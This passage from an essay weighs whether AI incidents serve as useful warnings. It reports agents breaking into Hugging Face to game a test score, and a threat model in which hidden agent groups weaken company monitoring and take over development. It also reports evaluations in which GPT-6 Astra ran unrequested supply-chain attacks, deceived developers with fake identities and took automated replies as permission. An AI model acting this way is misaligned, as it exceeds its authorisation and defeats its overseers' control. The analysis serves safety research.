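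Cotra's 50% refers to how far agents have moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not to a probability. She thinks another jump of the same size could motivate them to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of this within about six months. The hidden group might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed more work to AI, the group could gain control of the development of later systems, when governments and armies also depended on those systems.

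One reader objected that almost no method of takeover would be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's date applies only to the hidden group, and that the rest of a takeover would take longer. The reply seems right, but many steps would remain, and a company could discover the group at any of them.

Comparing the break-in to part of a takeover helps show what to watch for, but it is less useful for judging how close a takeover is, because the missing steps might be much harder than the completed ones. As far as investigators could tell, the agents were only trying to get a better test score. Most of them stopped at once early on 12 July, for reasons nobody has explained. But Cotra points out that they weren't trying very hard to avoid human investigators, and could easily have done so if they had been trying to evade people instead of the automated scorer. Future groups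 might hide better, so she isn't sure there will be another warning this clear.

### No second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic about what warnings can achieve. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives their central claim that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default if they build it. In their book, they distinguish the time before an AI can kill everyone from the time after. Engineers can correct mistakes they make before that point, but afterwards the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed and engineers would get no second attempt.

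Christiano agrees that some failures would be permanent, so the main disagreement is about how much people can learn beforehand. If he is right that July's agents resembled future ones, researchers can study the early steps of a takeover while the agents are still weak enough to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares think the change in the AI's power undermines such tests. A weak system has good reason to cooperate, or has never had an alternative worth taking, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it could take over. Carlsmith also raised the possibility that misaligned systems would behave well while waiting for such a chance.

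Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026) described the summer's incidents as a series of secret AI "civilizations" that formed, died out and started again. They emphasised how long OpenAI took to disclose the attack and how much worse it was than the first announcements implied. These complaints are compatible with Christiano's view, because if companies miss or hide mild failures, it hardly matters whether those failures could have taught them enough.

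In terms of the formula, Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with the case where a single error causes total loss and no further actions follow. A lower error rate then helps only by making that error less likely. Halving a superintelligence's ordinary mistakes would not help if its worst action came from pursuing the wrong goal very competently.

### What incidents teach

Aviation is an example of a dangerous technology that became safer through its failures. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in flight. The airline stopped its Comet flights, made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and resumed flights in March. Another Comet broke up about two weeks later. Investigators then put a whole aircraft in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the cabin burst. The test showed that metal fatigue had weakened it. Designers of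 later airliners used the findings.

The Comet's history supports both sides. People learned a lesson from it that protected millions of later passengers, but they also repaired what they could think of and tried again too soon, much as OpenAI did when it restarted its test in July.

Airlines improved partly because independent investigators publish their findings and pilots and engineers report near misses. AI developers have no equivalent system. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, a post on LessWrong, calls for outside auditors of AI systems that companies use internally, compulsory logs of untested models, and reports of every serious incident. It adds that July's attack was discovered by luck, partly because Hugging Face had gone public.

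The comparison has two limits. Investigators can study an air crash afterward, but a permanent loss of control might leave nobody alive to study it. Training might also teach an AI model to pass inspections, whereas metal fatigue doesn't adapt to them. But neither limit applies strongly to a break-in like July's, from which investigators learned a great deal in six days.

Liam Robins, the blogger whose p(doom) rose to 17.42%, still counts the recent warnings as good news. People had feared that AI would go straight from harmless to deadly, leaving no time to react, and he takes the past year as evidence that the danger grows gradually. He also doubled his estimate of the chance that humanity comes close to doom but avoids it, though he still thinks people would probably fail to stop a misaligned AGI.

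Other commentators find the July attack less revealing about AI. Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI* mentions observers who thought OpenAI was blaming its models for decisions that executives and engineers had made. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that some experts suspect a better test environment would have prevented the escape. It adds that AI systems had cheated on tests for years and had recently become excellent hackers, so the combination wasn't very surprising.

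If careless people caused the attack, better management can prevent the next one, which is a reason for optimism. But careless managers would do more damage with a stronger model, so even if this criticism changes who should fix the problem, it doesn't show that the problem will stay small.

### Fewer mistakes and stronger defences

More capable systems make fewer ordinary mistakes. Alexander recalls that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after somebody put down two and then added another, but GPT-4 could. If most of the damage from AI came from failures like bad arithmetic or misunderstood instructions, later models might well do less damage in total, even if they were given more work and more access.

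In the July attack, by contrast, the agents understood the task well and, on METR's reading, recognised that the attack was unethical. Their greater ability made the attack possible. So as systems grow more capable, the overall error rate may fall while a growing share of the remaining errors is deliberate.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect less damage even when systems fail. They argue that AI will spread slowly because organisations take years to change how they work and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Slow adoption would limit how many consequential actions systems take and how much access they have. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, which would reduce the damage from each error.

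Hugging Face's defence fits this view fairly well, since the company caught the attack itself and used another AI model to work out what had happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that, alongside the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take unnecessary services off the internet, fix weaknesses within hours and make sure they can isolate a compromised system. He said the tools to protect against AI attacks already exist, and admitted that none of his advice was new.

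Slow adoption protects less against systems that developers use internally. The research model that did most of the damage in July had no customers. A company can give thousands of copies of a new model access to its own computers long before a cautious hospital buys one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk. But they add that governments still have to choose among many speculative dangers.

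At least one safety researcher has become far more optimistic as models have improved. David Dalrymple says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* that his p(doom) fell from 70-something percent in 2022 to under 5%. But he also considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans inevitable. His p(doom) evidently excludes that outcome, which many people would call doom.

### Tests that point in opposite directions

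If newer models were steadily becoming better behaved, that would be strong evidence against the argument about ignored errors. OpenAI has published results of this sort from a test it built after the Hugging Face break-in, which checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

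OpenAI reports that in a separate simulation of more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data.

AISI tested the same models and found the reverse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations in which the models could attack software outside the scope of their task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker hides malicious code in software that others will install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.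 It still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

| Test | Older model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Newer model (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond its target on a hard or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,000 tasks | Baseline | About half |
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

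The AISI result has important limits. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and it warned that a model might have noticed signs of a simulation. A model that thought nothing was real could be more willing to attack, or could behave unusually well because it suspected a test. AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly try the same thing outside a simulation.

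How often a model completes an attack depends on its skill as well as its willingness. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs, but one succeeds in a sixth of its attempts and the other in three-quarters. They would complete attacks in about 7% and 30% of runs, close to the real results, even though they try equally often. AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised activities at a higher rate overall, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. But the expected loss is about the same whether harm rises because a model tries more often or because it succeeds more often.

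Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who said no might have prevented some of the attacks, but a company that replaced its supervisors with automatic replies would get the behaviour AISI saw.

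OpenAI got its 0% by grading its own model on a test it had designed around a famous failure, and it acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits its results. A small test could also miss rare failures. If a model completes 100 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 1,000 such runs, the rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million difficult tasks.

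The most likely explanation for the conflict is that OpenAI reduced the particular misbehaviour it had seen in July, while other kinds remained or grew. If so, people can reduce the errors they take seriously, but those they haven't noticed may persist. AISI similarly says that past incidents are valuable for testing, but warns that researchers must also find failures that earlier models never showed. Models also find forbidden routes easily. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in another set of AISI's hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time.

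### Observations that would separate the two views

Researchers could test the claim about concealment by having a team train a model not to cheat in several known ways, while keeping other ways secret from the team. If all kinds of cheating fell by about the same amount, the model would seem to have learned not to cheat. If the known kinds disappeared and the secret kinds stayed the same or rose, the model would be learning from penalties what to avoid showing. The result would be more convincing if it held over several generations of models and in settings that a model couldn't distinguish from real work.

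To test the claim about damage, developers would have to report every serious escape or break-in, including those that did no harm, along with how many actions their agents had taken and how long people took to stop them. If the damage per incident stayed flat for several generations while models became much stronger, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look more plausible. If total losses rose even though the error rate fell, the example of the more capable successor would fairly describe the industry. Counting only the incidents that reach the news would overstate the typical damage, because the most damaging ones are the hardest to keep quiet.

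Christiano's comparison would gain support if agents began to deceive or obstruct people to keep working, or tried to stay active after their task had ended. It would lose support if much stronger agents, given impossible tasks and every opportunity to do these things, reliably stopped to ask for help. In that case, July's attack would look more like the result of one badly designed test. But this evidence would count only if someone also checked that the agents weren't behaving well just because they suspected a test.

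Yudkowsky and Soares's view is harder to test, because it fits both a string of contained failures and a string of successes. They expect weak systems to fail in ways that people survive, and a weak system's good behaviour might not last. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces a reply to their book with the complaint that their view fits either outcome, and the complaint has some force. The closest available test is whether researchers can use weaker models to predict how stronger ones will behave before anyone builds them. If published predictions kept coming true even when abilities jumped, there would be less reason to expect a sudden change at superintelligence. But a prediction about a system that could defeat everyone would still have to be right the first time.
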